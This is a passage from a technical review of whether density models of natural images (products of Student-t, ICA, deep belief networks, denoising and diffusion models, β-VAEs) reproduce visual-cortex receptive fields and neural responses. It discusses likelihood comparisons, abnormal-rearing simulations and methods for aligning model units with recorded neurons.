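The first term strengthens connections between units that are active together, and the second weakens connections strong enough to produce this joint activity in the model's own samples.

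Trained on simple synthetic inputs, the model developed ocular dominance and a more precise retinotopic map. It also reproduced the characteristic effects of strabismus and monocular deprivation. The learning rule may explain these effects. Misaligned eyes are seldom active together, so a hidden unit is less likely to connect to both, and an eye without patterned input cannot compete for connections. But any rule that strengthens connections between co-active units would have similar effects, so although a density model is consistent with these rearing experiments, the simulations don't show that one is needed.

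Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained a single-layer PoT, ICA and K-means on 100,000 pairs of patches from stereo photographs, filtered to imitate six kinds of abnormal rearing. The table compares the results for four of these kinds of rearing with experiments on cats.

| Visual input | Cats | PoT |
|---|---|---|
| One eye covered | 1 of 84 cells responded to the covered eye | No unit preferred the covered eye |
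| Eyes covered in alternation | 55–91% of cells monocular | 89% of units monocular |
| Horizontal detail for one eye, vertical for the other | 25–35% of cells binocular, compared with 85% normally | 69% of units binocular, compared with 83% normally |
| Strabismus | About 80% of cells monocular, none strongly binocular | 2% of units strongly binocular, most dominated by one eye |

Hunt and colleagues called the match highly faithful. Every change in the model is in the same direction as in cats, but the effect in the third row is much weaker in the model. Precise comparisons are difficult because the cat studies used different methods and somewhat subjective categories.

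The three algorithms again gave similar results, except when monocular deprivation was combined with some normal input. Kittens that spend most of the day with one eye covered can keep good vision in that eye if they also have a short period of normal vision. With PoT and K-means, 10% normal input likewise preserved many responses to the covered eye, but with ICA the recovery was much weaker. Hunt and colleagues suggested that the ICA model, which had half as many units, had too few to represent the less common input. The difference would then reflect overcompleteness rather than whether an algorithm estimates a density.

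When the training images contained mainly one orientation, many receptive fields lost their orientation, so the team mixed 10% normal patches into the two striped conditions. They suggested that these patches might stand in for the structure that exists in cortex before the eyes open, which their models otherwise leave out.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Hunt and colleagues proposed rearing animals with sparse noise, in which most pixels are close to grey and a few are extreme. A PoT trained on half sparse noise and half photographs learned receptive fields concentrated on a few pixels, most with little selectivity for orientation. Gaussian noise had a much weaker effect. The rearing experiment would be a strong test of whether sparseness explains simple cells, but it would not single out the PoT, since ICA gave similar results. K-means differed in detail, learning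 many low-frequency fields from the mixtures of noise and photographs, but sparse noise also changed its receptive fields greatly.

Manipulating movement would distinguish the objectives better. The HPoT learns from single patches, so their order doesn't affect its target density. Slow feature analysis, by contrast, depends entirely on order. If successive frames are independent, every single-frame function with unit variance has an expected squared change of 2 between frames, so no function is slower than another. Past frames also don't help temporal prediction if they are unrelated to the next one.

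Moving Gaussian noise with a natural spectrum reverses the test:

| Training input | ISA or HPoT | Slow feature analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in random order | Complex-like units | No preferred solution |
| Moving Gaussian noise with a natural spectrum | No preferred filters after whitening | Complex-like units |

The video model of Berkes, Turner and Sahani is a density model, but it doesn't belong in the middle column because it also depends on the order of the frames. If the cortex needed ordered frames, that would count against density models of single images, but not against those of video.

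The test would be harder to apply to animals than to models. Orientation tuning already exists when the eyes open, so complex cells might remain after either treatment for reasons unrelated to learning. Experimenters would have to look for a change from the animal's initial state and measure full phase tuning curves as well as F1/F0.

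## Does a better density model look more like cortex?

If cortex-like units arise because a model captures the statistics of natural images, then a model that captures them better should have more cortex-like units. A direct test would measure how well each model fits images and how closely its units match neurons, then check whether the match improves with the fit across a series of models. The most relevant likelihood comparisons measure only the fit, but they include a pair of models in which the one that fits better has less cortex-like filters.

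### Likelihood in bits per component

The usual measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood on images that the model did not see in training. For a patch x with D components, which may be pixels or whitened coordinates, it is

−log₂ p(x) / D,

averaged over many test patches. Lower is better. The score equals the number of bits per component that an ideal code based on the model would need to store real patches, up to a constant set by the precision of storage. It is also the sum of two parts, the entropy of the images and the KL divergence from the true density to the model's. The entropy is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' scores shows which is closer to the truth.

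A small advantage of 0.1 bits per component comes to 25.6 bits over 256 components, so the better model typically gives a patch about 50 million times the density. The scores also depend on the units of measurement. Doubling every pixel value adds one bit per component to every model's score, so scores are comparable only when the models use the same data and preprocessing.

Osindero and colleagues could not compute this measure for the HPoT. They could compute the energy of any patch, but not the normaliser Z, so they knew each log-probability only up to an unknown constant. This constant cancels when two patches are compared under the same model, but it differs between models, so it must be known to compare their log-probabilities. Contrastive divergence trains the model without computing Z, which therefore remains unknown after training. The team acknowledged that it had no straightforward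 way to compare its overcomplete densities with those of overcomplete ICA.

In his thesis, Osindero used denoising to test indirectly whether a model had captured the structure of natural images, since such a model should help to infer a clean image from a noisy one. Denoising later became the basis of much better density models.

### How much oriented filters add

ICA has a known normaliser, so its likelihood is easy to compute. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) used this to measure how much a density model gains from oriented filters.

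The comparison works because whitened patches stay white under any rotation of their coordinates. A random rotation gives filters with no regular structure, while ICA chooses the rotation that makes the outputs as independent as possible, which gives localised, oriented filters. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how much the choice of filters contributes.

The team used 7 by 7 pixel patches, in colour and in grey, and averaged the results over ten training and test sets. They also fitted a spherical model, in which the density of a whitened patch depends only on the patch's vector length, or overall contrast.

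| Model | Grey images, bits per component | Colour images, bits per component |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Principal components analysis | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| ICA | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| Spherical model | 1.65 | 1.67 |

ICA outperformed random whitening by 0.09 bits on grey images. Its advantage was similar when measured by the redundancy left among the filter outputs. Random whitening removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per component from the grey pixels, and ICA removed a further 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of the total. For colour images, the further reduction was 3.2% of the total. Larger patches did not change the result much.

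On grey images, the spherical model improved on random whitening by more than three times as much as ICA did. After whitening, the spherical model has two adjustable parameters, while ICA has 1,176 for the same patches, of which 1,128 specify the rotation and 48 specify the shapes of the output densities.

The HPoT includes ICA and a spherical model as its two extremes. If each filter has its own pool, the complete model is a form of ICA. If a single pool weights every whitened filter equally, the energy depends only on the sum of all the squared outputs, which rotation does not change. The density is spherical, so random filters work as well as Gabor functions. Moving from the first extreme to the second improves the fit to photographs but removes any reason for the filters to be oriented.

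The spherical model has a counterpart in biology, although not in the shape of receptive fields. Neurons throughout the early visual system adjust their responses to the contrast of the surrounding image. Physiologists often describe this as divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the activity of a group of neurons. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that the spherical model corresponds to this kind of normalisation. In their preliminary work, normalisation combined with oriented filters improved the result by about 10%, and normalisation alone was only 2% worse.

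*Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015) went further by learning which filters normalise which. On patches of 8 by 8 pixels with the mean removed, its model had an average log-likelihood of 151.5 nats, compared with 126.8 for a model based on ICA, a gain of 0.57 bits per component. This large improvement in fit came from an operation that neurons also seem to perform. But two other models, MCGSM and RNADE, fit the same patches even better, and both predict each pixel from the ones before it in a fixed order, which is not a plausible description of V1.

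One objection to the comparison is that bits measure the amount of structure but not its importance. Smooth changes in brightness account for most of the redundancy in a photograph, while the edges that identify an object may account for very little. Eichhorn and colleagues accept that higher-order structure matters for perception and do not rule out that it helped shape receptive fields, but they doubt that linear ICA captures the part that matters. Patches drawn from their ICA model looked no more like photographs than patches drawn from the random model.

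They also measured how well each set of filters preserves an image when the outputs are rounded for compression. For the same squared error in the pixels, principal component analysis (PCA) needed up to 1 bit per component less than ICA. PCA filters are at right angles to each other, so rounding divides the space of images into rectangular boxes. ICA filters are not at right angles in pixel space, so the boxes are slanted, and points in a slanted box lie further from its centre on average than points in a cube of the same volume.

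Earlier studies had found larger gains for ICA. One reported an advantage of 15 to 20% for learned filters, but its images had first been band-pass filtered, which removes much of the pairwise correlation and makes everything else look relatively larger. Another reported more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues reanalysed the same images and could not reproduce that figure. They could not explain the difference because the earlier estimation procedure was unclear.

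### Deep belief networks and a mixture of two Gaussians

The argument for hierarchical models is that additional layers capture what a single-layer model such as ICA misses. Theis, Gerwinn and colleagues (2011), in *In All Likelihood, Deep Belief Is Not Enough*, tested this on deep belief networks, the family that includes the model with V2-like corner detectors.

The density of a two-layer network is hard to compute for two reasons. The top layer has an unknown normaliser, and the density of a patch is a sum over every possible pattern of hidden units, about 10³⁰ patterns for 100 binary units. Theis and his co-authors found a practical estimate of the sum. Let q* be the unnormalised density of the first layer and r* that of the second, and let h be a pattern of hidden units. Then

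p(x) = (q*(x) / Z) · ⟨r*(h) / q*(h)⟩,

where the average runs over patterns h drawn from the first layer's response to x, and Z is the normaliser of the second layer. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Compute q*(x), which has a simple formula for a restricted Boltzmann machine.
2. Draw hidden patterns for the patch and average the factor by which the second layer makes them more or less probable than the first layer did.
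3. Divide by Z.

Annealed importance sampling estimates the normalising constant Z. It starts from a density whose normaliser is known, moves samples through a chain of intermediate densities towards the target, and estimates how the normaliser changes along the chain. It needs to run only once per model.

For a network small enough to score exactly, the true score was 2.0483 bits per component and the estimate was 2.0484. Adding two more layers improved the true score by only 0.0004 bits. If whitening gives every component a variance of one, a single Gaussian scores ½ log₂(2πe) = 2.0471 bits per component, so the small network had learned almost nothing beyond what a Gaussian captures.

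The main comparison used 4 by 4 patches and networks with 100 hidden units in each layer. These networks did better, and they beat a mixture of Gaussians that shared one round shape and differed only in their centres. But they did worse than a mixture of just two Gaussians, both centred on zero, with freely adjustable covariances. Networks trained on 20 by 20 patches also did worse than simpler models.

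A simple calculation shows why two Gaussians can do so well. Suppose half of all patches have a variance of 0.2 in each of 15 components and the other half have a variance of 1.8. The overall variance is one, so a single Gaussian scores 2.05 bits. A mixture with one Gaussian for each kind of patch scores at most 1.75, because it can use a narrow density for low-contrast patches and a wide one for high-contrast ones. The bow-tie plot has its shape for the same reason, which is that the components of a patch share a common scale.

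The first layer of the deep belief network cannot represent a changing scale in this way, because the Gaussians in its mixture differ only in their centres. A second layer changes how often each centre is used, but not the centres or the width. The network therefore has to scatter many narrow Gaussians to imitate a wide one.

The second layer improved the score by only about 0.05 bits per component in the smaller model and 0.01 bits in the larger one, although the larger one had 2,000 units in its second layer. The second layer added less when the first layer was better. With the best settings, a third layer had no effect or made the score slightly worse.

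Theis and colleagues explained these small gains by calculating what an ideal second layer could achieve. They assumed that, after layer-by-layer training, the second layer perfectly reproduces the hidden patterns that real patches evoke in the first. Sampling a patch from this model means choosing a real patch, computing a hidden pattern for it, and generating a new patch from that pattern. The result is a blurred copy of the training data, whose blur depends on how much information the first layer discards. The researchers called the ideal model's log-likelihood the potential log-likelihood.

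For their first layer, the potential log-likelihood corresponded to a score no better than 1.72 bits per component. That estimate was optimistic, and it was still getting worse at the largest number of samples used. A mixture of five Gaussians scored better. An imperfect second layer could exceed the potential log-likelihood, but only by accident, because the training procedure is not designed to do so. Training all the layers together afterwards slightly improved the 4 by 4 networks, but they still scored worse than the two Gaussians. It did not improve the larger network.

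This result weakens the idea that V2-like units are evidence of a good density model. The network in the V2 comparison had a sparsity penalty, and the one in the likelihood comparison had connections within its upper layers, but both had the same kind of first layer, with spherical Gaussians of fixed width. A network can evidently develop edge and corner detectors even when it belongs to a family of models that describes the density of images poorly.

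### Models that represent covariance

Theis and colleagues limited their conclusion to the simple layers they had tested. They expected two more elaborate models, the mcRBM and the mPoT, to describe images much better. The mcRBM is a restricted Boltzmann machine with separate hidden units for the mean of each pixel and for the covariances between pixels. The mPoT adds units for the mean to a product of Student-t model.

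The HPoT is closer to these models than to the networks that performed worse. Given its auxiliary variables, an image has a zero-mean Gaussian distribution whose covariance changes from image to image, as in the mixture that performed best. The deep belief network's poorer performance is therefore no evidence that the HPoT fits images badly.

But a better first layer would not necessarily make a better hierarchy. The potential log-likelihood of an mPoT might be barely higher than the likelihood it already has, and then another layer could add almost nothing. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues had put a second layer on an mPoT and found that its samples looked more realistic. Theis and colleagues warned against judging models by how their samples look, because this had already led to an overly favourable view of deep belief networks.

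Stacked ICA is a cleaner case because an ICA layer keeps all the information in a patch. The layer's potential log-likelihood is therefore as high as any model's can be, and adding layers is guaranteed to help. The added layers improved the fit significantly, but other models without a hierarchy still fitted images better. As of 2011, Theis and colleagues knew of no hierarchical model that had convincingly beaten much simpler ones.

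### Learning a density by removing noise

Newer models avoid the normaliser Z by learning the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p(x), which is called the score function. It gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more probable fastest. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z does not depend on x, the normaliser drops out of the gradient.

Denoising score matching learns this slope from noisy images. Take a clean image x and add Gaussian noise of variance t to get y. For the density of noisy images,

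−∇ log p(y) = (y − x̂) / t,

where x̂ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. This average is also the guess with the smallest expected squared error. A network that learns to remove noise as accurately as possible therefore learns the slope of the density. For a single pixel with a standard Gaussian density and noise of variance one, the best guess is y/2, and the formula gives y − y/2 = y/2. The noisy pixel has a variance of two, so the exact slope is also y/2.

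The slope at one noise level may not be enough to recover the density. If the data form two separate clusters, there are no data in the region between them to determine their relative heights. Contrastive divergence has a similar weakness. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, learn the slope at many noise levels. When the noise is strong enough, the clusters merge, and the slopes at those noise levels contain the missing information about relative height.

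Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, used this to recover the normaliser as well. Their network computes an energy E(y, t) for a noisy image and its noise level. Training matches two slopes, one with respect to the image and one with respect to the noise level:

∂E/∂t = ⟨d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²)⟩,

where d is the number of dimensions and the average runs over the clean images that could have produced y. The second condition keeps the energies consistent from one noise level to the next. At the highest level, the images are almost pure Gaussian noise, whose normaliser is known, and this fixes the constant for all the other levels.

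They showed the difference on a mixture of two 1,000-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. Its samples lie close to two separate spheres. Matching only the slope with respect to the image gave the wrong relative heights of the density, while matching both slopes recovered the true density.

The model scored 3.36 bits per dimension on ImageNet64, a standard set of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Other scores in the same comparison ranged from 3.81 for Glow (2018) to 2.99 for TarFlow (2024). Guth and colleagues caution that the method of shrinking the images, the conversion from continuous densities to discrete pixel values, and the type of estimate can each shift a score by half a bit or more. The ranking of models with similar scores therefore means little.

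Two papers from 2026 build on this method. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* reports a better likelihood on the same images, about the same as flow matching, which scores 3.31. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* extends the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and finds that matching the extra slope also improves denoising.

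Guth and colleagues also trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of photographs, and the networks assigned almost identical probabilities to each image. This is strong evidence that the learned density reflects the images and not the particular training set. It does not show whether the two networks have the same units, because very different internal features can produce the same density. Comparing such a model with cortex requires units that researchers can interpret and probe, which a large denoising network does not readily provide.

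### Sparse coding trained as a diffusion model

The model of Yun and colleagues is trained this way and has units that researchers can probe. It adds a matrix M of learned interactions to sparse coding. Its basis functions are again Φ and its coefficients z.

Computing the density exactly would require an integral over all the coefficients. Yun and colleagues replaced the integral with the peak value of its integrand, which occurs at the coefficients z* that minimise the energy for a given image. The slope of the log-density is then approximately (Φz* − x)/σ², and the denoised image is Φz*. Training adds noise to a photograph, finds z*, and adjusts the parameters to bring Φz* closer to the clean photograph.

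The network finds z* by repeated updates. Each update to a unit depends on how well its basis function matches the image, a fixed penalty for being active, and the activity of other units. Units with overlapping basis functions compete, because they explain the same pixels. The matrix M adds excitation or inhibition between units, depending on which features tend to occur together. As the noise increases, the network gives M more weight, so it relies more on what it has learned about which features occur together.

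To measure what M contributes, the team trained an otherwise identical model with every interaction set to zero. This model filled noisy regions with false edges because it treated each feature separately. The full model removed noise much better, keeping continuous contours and suppressing isolated edges.

The sparse coding model nearly matched a deep diffusion model with the same number of parameters. The diffusion model was a U-Net, the standard network for this task, and samples from the two models looked equally good. This shows that a model with a simple, explicit energy function can nearly match a conventional deep network of its own size. The comparison does not extend to the largest image generators, because this U-Net was small and lacked the attention layers that many diffusion models use.

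After training on greyscale natural scenes, M resembled the horizontal connections in the upper layers of V1. Its strongest excitatory interactions joined units with similar orientations, as those connections do, and reached further across the image than the competition between overlapping basis functions. Inhibitory interactions depended less on orientation.

Yun and colleagues compared the pattern qualitatively with published V1 anatomy. They did not fit the model to recorded neurons or measured connection lengths. Edges in photographs often continue along lines and smooth curves, so other models that learn which edges occur together might develop similar connections. Still, nothing in the model required M to favour aligned edges.

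The model also makes predictions about V1. Slightly exciting one unit sends activity through the interactions, but only to units that the image has already activated. If the image contains a faint or noisy line, the excitation should spread along the line when it matches the unit's preferred orientation and vanish when it is perpendicular. Existing experiments partly support these predictions. In one, stimulating a single V1 neuron while the animal saw a high-contrast pattern suppressed nearby neurons, most strongly when the pattern matched the neuron's preferred orientation. Other work found that the surround of a receptive field can change from suppressive to facilitating at low contrast. None of these experiments tested the predicted spread along a faint line.

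### Units that detach from the image

When the team trained the model on photographs of faces, more than 30% of the units ended up without a direct connection to the image, with basis functions close to zero.

The energy function shows how such a unit can act as a higher layer. Suppose unit i has no basis function, inhibits itself with strength Mᵢᵢ, and has no links to other detached units. Let s = −Σⱼ Mᵢⱼzⱼ be its total excitation from the attached units. Minimising the energy over its activity, which cannot be negative, gives

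zᵢ = max(0, s − λᵢ) / Mᵢᵢ,

and lowers the energy by γ · max(0, s − λᵢ)² / (2Mᵢᵢ). Here λᵢ is the unit's sparsity cost and γ the strength of the prior. The unit therefore behaves like a second-layer detector with a threshold. With λᵢ = 1 and Mᵢᵢ = 1, an input of 0.8 from one attached unit has no effect. Two such inputs give s = 1.6, which activates the unit at 0.6 and lowers the energy by 0.18γ. The unit makes a combination of features more probable without favouring either feature by itself.

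Yun and colleagues tested how much the detached units matter by replacing their activity with averages. Denoising became much worse when the noise was strong and the model had to supply missing parts of the face. In the intact model, the most probable ways of altering a face included coordinated changes to distant parts, such as moving both eyes together. Without the detached units, the changes still followed contours, but they were no longer coordinated across distant parts and didn't preserve the face as a whole.

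The model formed a second layer without one being specified, which makes this a more natural hierarchy than a stack that researchers build in advance. Some built-in structure helped, however. The working version represents images at several scales, with connections between neighbouring scales and the same basis functions at every position. The evidence for detached units comes from faces, while the match to V1 connections comes from natural scenes, so no single trained model has shown both.

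### Whether fit and resemblance rise together

None of these results establishes that likelihood and biological match rise together. Yun and colleagues come closest, showing that adding M improved denoising and produced connections like those in V1. Denoising is closely tied to likelihood, because the error in the slope, summed over all noise levels, limits how far a diffusion model's density can be from the true one. But they did not report likelihoods on a test set. The model without M also could not have developed such connections, so only the model with M could have turned out more like V1 in this respect.

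The shuffled-video control of Berkes, Turner and Sahani is a second partial case. The fit and the filters both got worse, but the F1/F0 ratios still looked like those in cortex, so whether resemblance fell along with the fit depends on how it is measured.

A better test would keep the architecture and the test images fixed, vary the amount of training or the number of units, and measure both likelihood and tuning in every version. The HPoT's missing likelihoods may now be obtainable with annealed importance sampling, which needs an energy function and a way to draw new samples from old ones. The HPoT has both, although the estimate could still be unreliable for a large overcomplete model.

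## Comparing model units with recorded neurons

A model unit can have the F1/F0 ratio and orientation bandwidth of a complex cell and still respond to different photographs than any real neuron does. To check, researchers show the same images to a model and an animal and compare the responses image by image. They use several comparison methods, and a model can score very well on one and poorly on another.

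### What a linear readout can hide

Most studies fit a linear readout. Researchers record a neuron's responses to a set of images, compute the responses of all the model's units to the same images, and find the weighted sum of unit responses that best matches the neuron's. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to images not used in the fitting. Testing on separate images is essential because a readout with more weights than images can reproduce almost any set of responses exactly.

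Noise limits the score, since a neuron responds differently each time the same image appears. If the noise in one presentation has as much variance as the part of the response that depends on the image, even a perfect model reaches a correlation of 0.71 with the response to a single presentation, and 0.95 with the average response to ten. Many studies therefore correct the score for this limit.

A high score shows that the units together carry the information in the neuron's response, but it doesn't show that any one unit behaves like the neuron. Suppose a model of faces has two independent units with variance one, z₁ for age and z₂ for smiling. Two neurons respond, relative to their average rates, as

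n₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and n₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

| Face | z₁ (age) | z₂ (smiling) | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A linear readout of the units predicts both neurons perfectly, but the best single unit explains only half of a neuron's variance, because the correlation between any unit and any neuron has a magnitude of 0.71. The labels "age" and "smiling", which describe the units well, are therefore poor descriptions of the neurons. If a neuron mixed 50 such units equally, the best single unit would explain 2% of its variance, although the readout would still explain all of it.

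Comparing population geometry can also miss a mismatch between individual units and neurons. This method measures how differently a population responds to each pair of images, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in the model and the brain. In the example, faces A and B are 1.41 apart and faces A and C are 1 apart for both the units and the neurons, so only a comparison of individual units with individual neurons reveals the mismatch.

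### Single latents and face neurons

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, made this comparison with a β-VAE. This is a variational autoencoder that maximises

⟨log p(x | z)⟩ − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where z contains the latent units, q is the network's estimate of them from the image x, and p(z) is a standard Gaussian prior. With β = 1, the objective is the usual lower bound on the log-density. A larger β keeps the estimates closer to the prior, in which the units are independent, at the cost of less accurate reconstructions. Single units then often come to control one recognisable property of the image, which researchers call disentangling.

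The recordings came from 159 neurons in AM, a face-selective patch of inferotemporal cortex that is much later than V1 in the visual pathway. Two macaques had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. Higgins and her co-authors trained 400 networks on mirror images of these faces, using 40 values of β and ten random starts for each. Without using neural data, they selected the 51 networks whose units agreed best with those of networks trained from other random starts.

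They scored each neuron by how unevenly a readout spread its weights over the units. If p_d is unit d's share of the total weight and D is the number of units, the score is

1 + Σ_d p_d log_D p_d.

A neuron's alignment score is 1 if a single model unit has all the weight and 0 if all units have equal weights. With 50 units, the score is 0.82 if two units share the weight equally and 0.41 if ten do. The overall score is an average across neurons, in which neurons with larger total weights count for more.

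The β-VAE's alignment was statistically indistinguishable from the ceiling the team obtained by aligning small subsets of the neurons with the full set. This ceiling was below 1 because some neurons had similar preferences. Alignment fell sharply when the team replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry much the same information, so the model's units matched something specific to the individual neurons.

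Every alternative model scored significantly lower. These included ICA, principal components analysis, an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder with β = 1, two face classifiers and the active appearance model, a largely hand-built description of facial shape and texture. Random units with the same sparseness also scored lower. Across the 400 β-VAEs, alignment and disentangling quality had a correlation of 0.96, and the relationship held among networks with the same β.

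Comparing the β-VAE with the ordinary variational autoencoder helps test whether better density models look more like cortex. Setting β above 1 makes the objective a looser bound on the log-density, but higher values of β typically gave better disentangling and, with it, better alignment with single neurons. Optimising the density bound alone therefore did not give the closest match in this experiment.

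Higgins and colleagues also reconstructed faces from the neurons' responses. They paired each model unit with one neuron, predicted the unit's value from that neuron alone, and passed the predictions to the model's decoder. The β-VAE needed only 12 neurons to reconstruct faces it had not seen in training, while the ordinary variational autoencoder needed 27 and the plain autoencoder 30. People who ranked the reconstructions found the β-VAE's better than the plain autoencoder's but no better than the ordinary variational autoencoder's.

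The alignment score does not fall when no unit predicts a neuron, or when one unit matches many neurons. In principle, a model could score 1 by explaining only ten of the 159 neurons, all with the same unit. The team therefore also counted how many different units were the best match for at least one neuron, and the β-VAE did better than the other models on this measure too.

Another measure was each neuron's highest correlation with a unit, divided by the sum of its correlations with all active units. The β-VAE again scored highest, but this ratio tends to favour models with few active units, and the β-VAE generally had fewer than the other models. For example, if the best correlation is 0.4 and every other one is a chance value of 0.05, the ratio is 0.44 with 11 active units and 0.14 with 50.

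Good alignment also did not mean that the model explained most of the neural activity. A single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as 50 units of the active appearance model in only about 10% of neurons. All the β-VAE units together explained less of the population's variance than the active appearance model did. Higgins and her co-authors attribute this partly to their small set of training faces, and found at least twice as many disentangled units when they used a more suitable set.

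The units were only moderately easy to name. The team asked 300 people to choose one of 17 labels for the change that each of 11 units produced in a face. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, and people often split between related labels such as hair density and hair length.

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, applied a similar model to brain scans of people looking at faces. Raters could interpret most of its latent units, and the units predicted the scans well. But brain scans average over many neurons, so this result cannot confirm the match to single neurons.

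### A hierarchical model of motion

*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* (Vafaii, Yates and Butts, 2023) compared four autoencoders that alignment could distinguish but linear readouts could not. All four had 420 latent units and were trained on simulated optic flow, the pattern of motion on the retina when an observer moves through a scene. The main model was a hierarchical variational autoencoder with its units in 21 groups at three spatial scales, where the distribution of each group depends on the groups before it. The others were a flat variational autoencoder and hierarchical and flat autoencoders with no probabilistic term in their objective.

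The team then fitted linear readouts to 141 neurons in macaque area MT, recorded while the animals viewed moving dots. The ranges in the table cover four values of β.

| Model | Hierarchical | Probabilistic | Mean correlation with MT neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | 0.49–0.52 |
| Flat variational autoencoder | No | Yes | 0.48–0.51 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | Yes | No | 0.48 |
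| Flat autoencoder | No | No | 0.50 |

With standard errors of about 0.02, these scores are practically the same. But when the team measured how much of each prediction depended on a few units, the hierarchical variational autoencoder was more aligned than the flat one at almost every value of β. Among autoencoders without a probabilistic term, the hierarchical one was also more aligned. The experiment therefore supports hierarchical latent structure, whether or not the model estimates a density.

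The hierarchical model's scores also depended on its training data, and were best for simulations with both a moving observer and a moving object. Correlations were 0.43 to 0.47 without the object and 0.47 to 0.48 with a stationary observer.

All four models scored about twice as high as DorsalNet (correlation 0.25), an earlier network trained on simulated drone footage. The scores are not directly comparable, because DorsalNet has to extract motion from video, while the autoencoders receive the velocity at each point directly. DorsalNet's score also appears to come from a smaller set of 84 neurons.

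### Which model quantity stands for a firing rate?

A fitted readout can rescale a unit or reverse its sign, so it hides a choice that researchers have to make when they compare units with neurons directly. Latent units in most variational autoencoders can be negative, but firing rates cannot. Suppose a latent follows z = A cos φ as a grating shifts through phase φ. Whether the unit counts as simple or complex depends on how the researcher converts z into a firing rate:

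| Firing rate | F1/F0 | Conventional class |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part of z | 1.57 | Simple |
| Absolute value of z | 0 | Complex |
| exp(z), with A = 1 | 0.89 | Complex |
| exp(z), with A = 2 | 1.40 | Simple |

The last two rows include spontaneous firing in the response to the grating. In these rows, raising the contrast could change a unit's classification from "complex" to "simple" even if the model's filters stay the same.

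One solution is to build the firing rate into the model. *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2024) uses latents that are spike counts drawn from Poisson distributions. Each unit's rate is its usual rate multiplied by a positive factor computed from the image. The objective then includes a penalty on firing that resembles the one in sparse coding, although the researchers did not add it explicitly. Trained on natural image patches with a linear decoder, the model learned Gabor-like features, while a standard Gaussian version learned principal components.

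*Brain-like variational inference*, by the same three researchers, treats the latent variable u as a membrane potential and sets the firing rate to exp(u). The researchers justify the exponential as an approximation to the spike threshold of real neurons and a convenient way to keep rates positive. Both models define in advance the quantity to compare with neural recordings.

### A V1 model adapted to a task

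The task-adapted V1 model of Meszéna and colleagues is a variational autoencoder with 1,799 latent units, trained on whitened natural image patches of 40 by 40 pixels. It models each patch as a linear combination of features plus noise. The latent units have a sparse Laplace prior, and a separate variable scales them all to represent contrast.

The recordings cover 15,027 neurons from 10 mice over six daily sessions. The mice had learned to lick when they saw a moving grating at 45 degrees (the Go stimulus) and not to lick when it was at 135 degrees (the NoGo stimulus). In the test sessions, the NoGo grating was at 135 degrees on the first day, then at 90, 75, 70, 65 and 60 degrees on the following days.

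To adapt the model to the task, the team kept the trained network and changed only the prior, using

q_T(z | x) ∝ q(z | x) · p_T(z) / p₀(z).

Here q is the original estimate, p₀ the prior for natural images and p_T the prior for the task. The task prior has one adjustable width per latent unit, which the team fitted to the gratings, not the neurons. This prior is wide for units that the expected gratings drive strongly and narrow for the rest, which suppresses their responses.

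The researchers compared population profiles, made by grouping neurons into 5-degree bins of preferred orientation and averaging the responses in each bin. On the fourth and fifth days, the mice's profiles had a dip at the orientation of the NoGo grating and a peak on either side. The model reproduced the fourth day's shape if its prior gave high probability to gratings at 45 and 90 degrees. A grating at 70 degrees mainly drives units tuned near 70, but the prior suppresses these more than units tuned closer to 45 or 90.

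| Gratings that the prior expects | Correlation with profiles of trained mice | Correlation with the change due to training |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural-image prior) | 0.53 | n/a |
| 45° and 135°, as in training | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| The actual pair on each day | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| 45° and 90° | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The winning prior was one of several the team tried, but the animals' behaviour independently supports it. Mistaken licks became less frequent during the second day, when the NoGo grating moved to 90 degrees, and more frequent from the third day on. This suggests that the mice adapted to the grating at 90 degrees and then stopped adapting.

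The task prior gives a smaller advantage on other measures. When the team predicted responses across stimuli, the average correlation was 0.80 with the task prior and 0.78 without it. For single trials, the values were 0.39 and 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.53. The analysis used only seven different gratings and left out neurons that preferred orientations below 30 or above 105 degrees.

These results cannot show whether the model has complex cells. Meszéna and her co-authors interpret the latents as membrane potentials and take their absolute values as firing rates. They average these rates over 50 phases to imitate a moving grating. If a latent varies with phase as A cos φ, its average response is about 0.64A whatever the starting phase, so this calculation removes the effect of phase. The recorded neurons' responses are also averaged over more than a second of a moving grating. The comparison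 is reasonable for orientation, but a model made only of simple cells could produce the same profiles as one made only of complex cells.

The profiles also average over individual neurons. They could agree even if no latent unit matched any neuron beyond its preferred orientation.

### Networks trained on recordings or on recognition

Training a network directly on neural responses shows how much of V1's activity a model can predict. Ding and colleagues trained convolutional networks on responses from mouse V1, with a shared set of features and a separate readout for each neuron. The networks also accounted for running, pupil size and eye movements. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to 100 held-out photographs was 0.71 after correction for noise.

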